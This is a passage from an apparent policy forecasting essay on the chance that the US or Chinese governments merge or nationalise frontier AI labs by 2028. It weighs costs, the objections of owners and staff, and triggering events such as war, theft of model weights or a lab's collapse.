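Altman's remark is weak evidence that he would accept a merger, because calling a government project desirable commits him to little when he also calls it unlikely. Casey Newton, a technology journalist quoted by Futurism, thought Altman did not want nationalisation, at least not yet. Newton's co-host Kevin Roose worried that the Anthropic dispute was "an early dress rehearsal" for it.

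In April, Matteo Wong and Lila Shroff of The Atlantic reported that AI companies were starting to consider that they could cease to exist, and that lawyers for the biggest firms were paying attention. One person with knowledge of the discussions told the magazine that officials had talked more about the Defense Production Act after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. The companies' fear of losing control to the state seems real, but a lab could lose control and still compete with the others.

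### The price and the public

Buying OpenAI at the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking in September would take most of a year's federal discretionary spending, and the owners of the other labs would need compensation too.

The buyer would also inherit OpenAI and Anthropic's future commitments, which total about $1.6 trillion. The total may be higher, since OpenAI alone put its commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years in late 2025, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. If the $1.6 trillion fell due evenly over eight years, the payments would be about $200 billion a year, nearly six times the total cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. Customer revenue would cover part of that if the merged lab kept selling to them.

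The government could avoid the purchase price by having shareholders swap their shares for shares in the merged company, as the owners of CNR did. But the shareholders would have to agree, and the owners of the strongest lab would have the least reason to. If officials mainly want a share of the profits or more oversight, they don't need a merger and have cheaper choices. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) compares ways for the government to own parts of AI companies and assesses which ones serve each aim.

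Staff could object too. According to Slashdot, 856 Google employees and 100 from OpenAI signed a letter in early 2026 urging their employers not to let the state use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. They might object less to a project with firm limits on both.

Public acceptance is harder to judge. Three of the eleven workshop participants thought the political climate ruled out nationalisation. Alex Karp of Palantir believes that has changed, and Fortune (2026) reports that he partly blames companies that lay off workers and credit AI to lift their share price. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for the state to seize the AI companies, and in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) he complains that many readers thought he was asking for a bailout and attacked him for it. A lawful merger would pay the owners well. Ackerman's comment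 section is only one example, but it suggests that some of the people keenest on public control would most hate those payments.

### Events that could change the odds

War is the most likely reason for a full merger. It would give Congress a motive to pass the necessary law quickly, as Wilson's Congress did before he took over the railways. A war over Taiwan would also cut off most new AI chips, which would give the government a much better reason to pool existing ones. In the Second World War, however, the United States relied largely on contracts with companies that remained separate.

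A Chinese lead would frighten the current administration. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, estimate that an American national project could speed up the growth of training compute by about two years, which would strongly appeal to a government that thought it was losing. But much of the gain could come from extra money, and the months spent combining labs would be hard to justify during a race.

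A major theft of model weights would more likely lead to strict security at each lab than to a merger. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national responsibility, not a private business decision. The state could guard several companies without merging them. A merger would become more likely if thefts continued even after the government took over the labs' security.

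How an AI disaster would affect the likelihood of a merger would depend on what went wrong. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned in an essay quoted by Axios that a loss of control is "entirely possible if we do not act". If one lab's model caused serious harm, the government might close that lab and license the others. If officials concluded that competition itself had caused the disaster, they would have a much stronger case for a single project.

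A lab's financial collapse is the most ordinary of these events and probably the most likely to reduce the number of labs. It would remove the two biggest obstacles to a merger, a high price and an owner who can refuse. Altman said in November 2025 that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025), but he might think differently if OpenAI were about to fail. After a collapse, the number of labs would depend on whether the state kept the failed lab running, as Schneier and Sanders want, or helped a competitor buy it.

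### The United States and China

A reasonable estimate is that the US government has a 5% to 10% chance of merging at least two of the country's five frontier developers by the end of 2028. Most of that probability comes from scenarios involving a rescue or a war. The chance that it merges all five into one project by then is perhaps 1% or 2%. These estimates are judgements, and someone who expects AI to transform military power within two years could reasonably double them. The government is much more likely to increase its control over the companies while keeping them separate than to do either.

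A merger of at least two of China's four leading labs by the same date seems slightly less likely, at around 5%, and a merger of all four might have a 2% chance. Beijing has more power than Washington to order a merger, and its shortage of chips gives it a better reason to. But it has been buying small stakes in several labs, its provinces want their own companies to succeed, and competition among the labs has produced models that much of the world uses. Almost no forecasters have studied the question for China, and its leaders could decide privately, so outsiders would probably get much less warning of a Chinese merger than of an American one.
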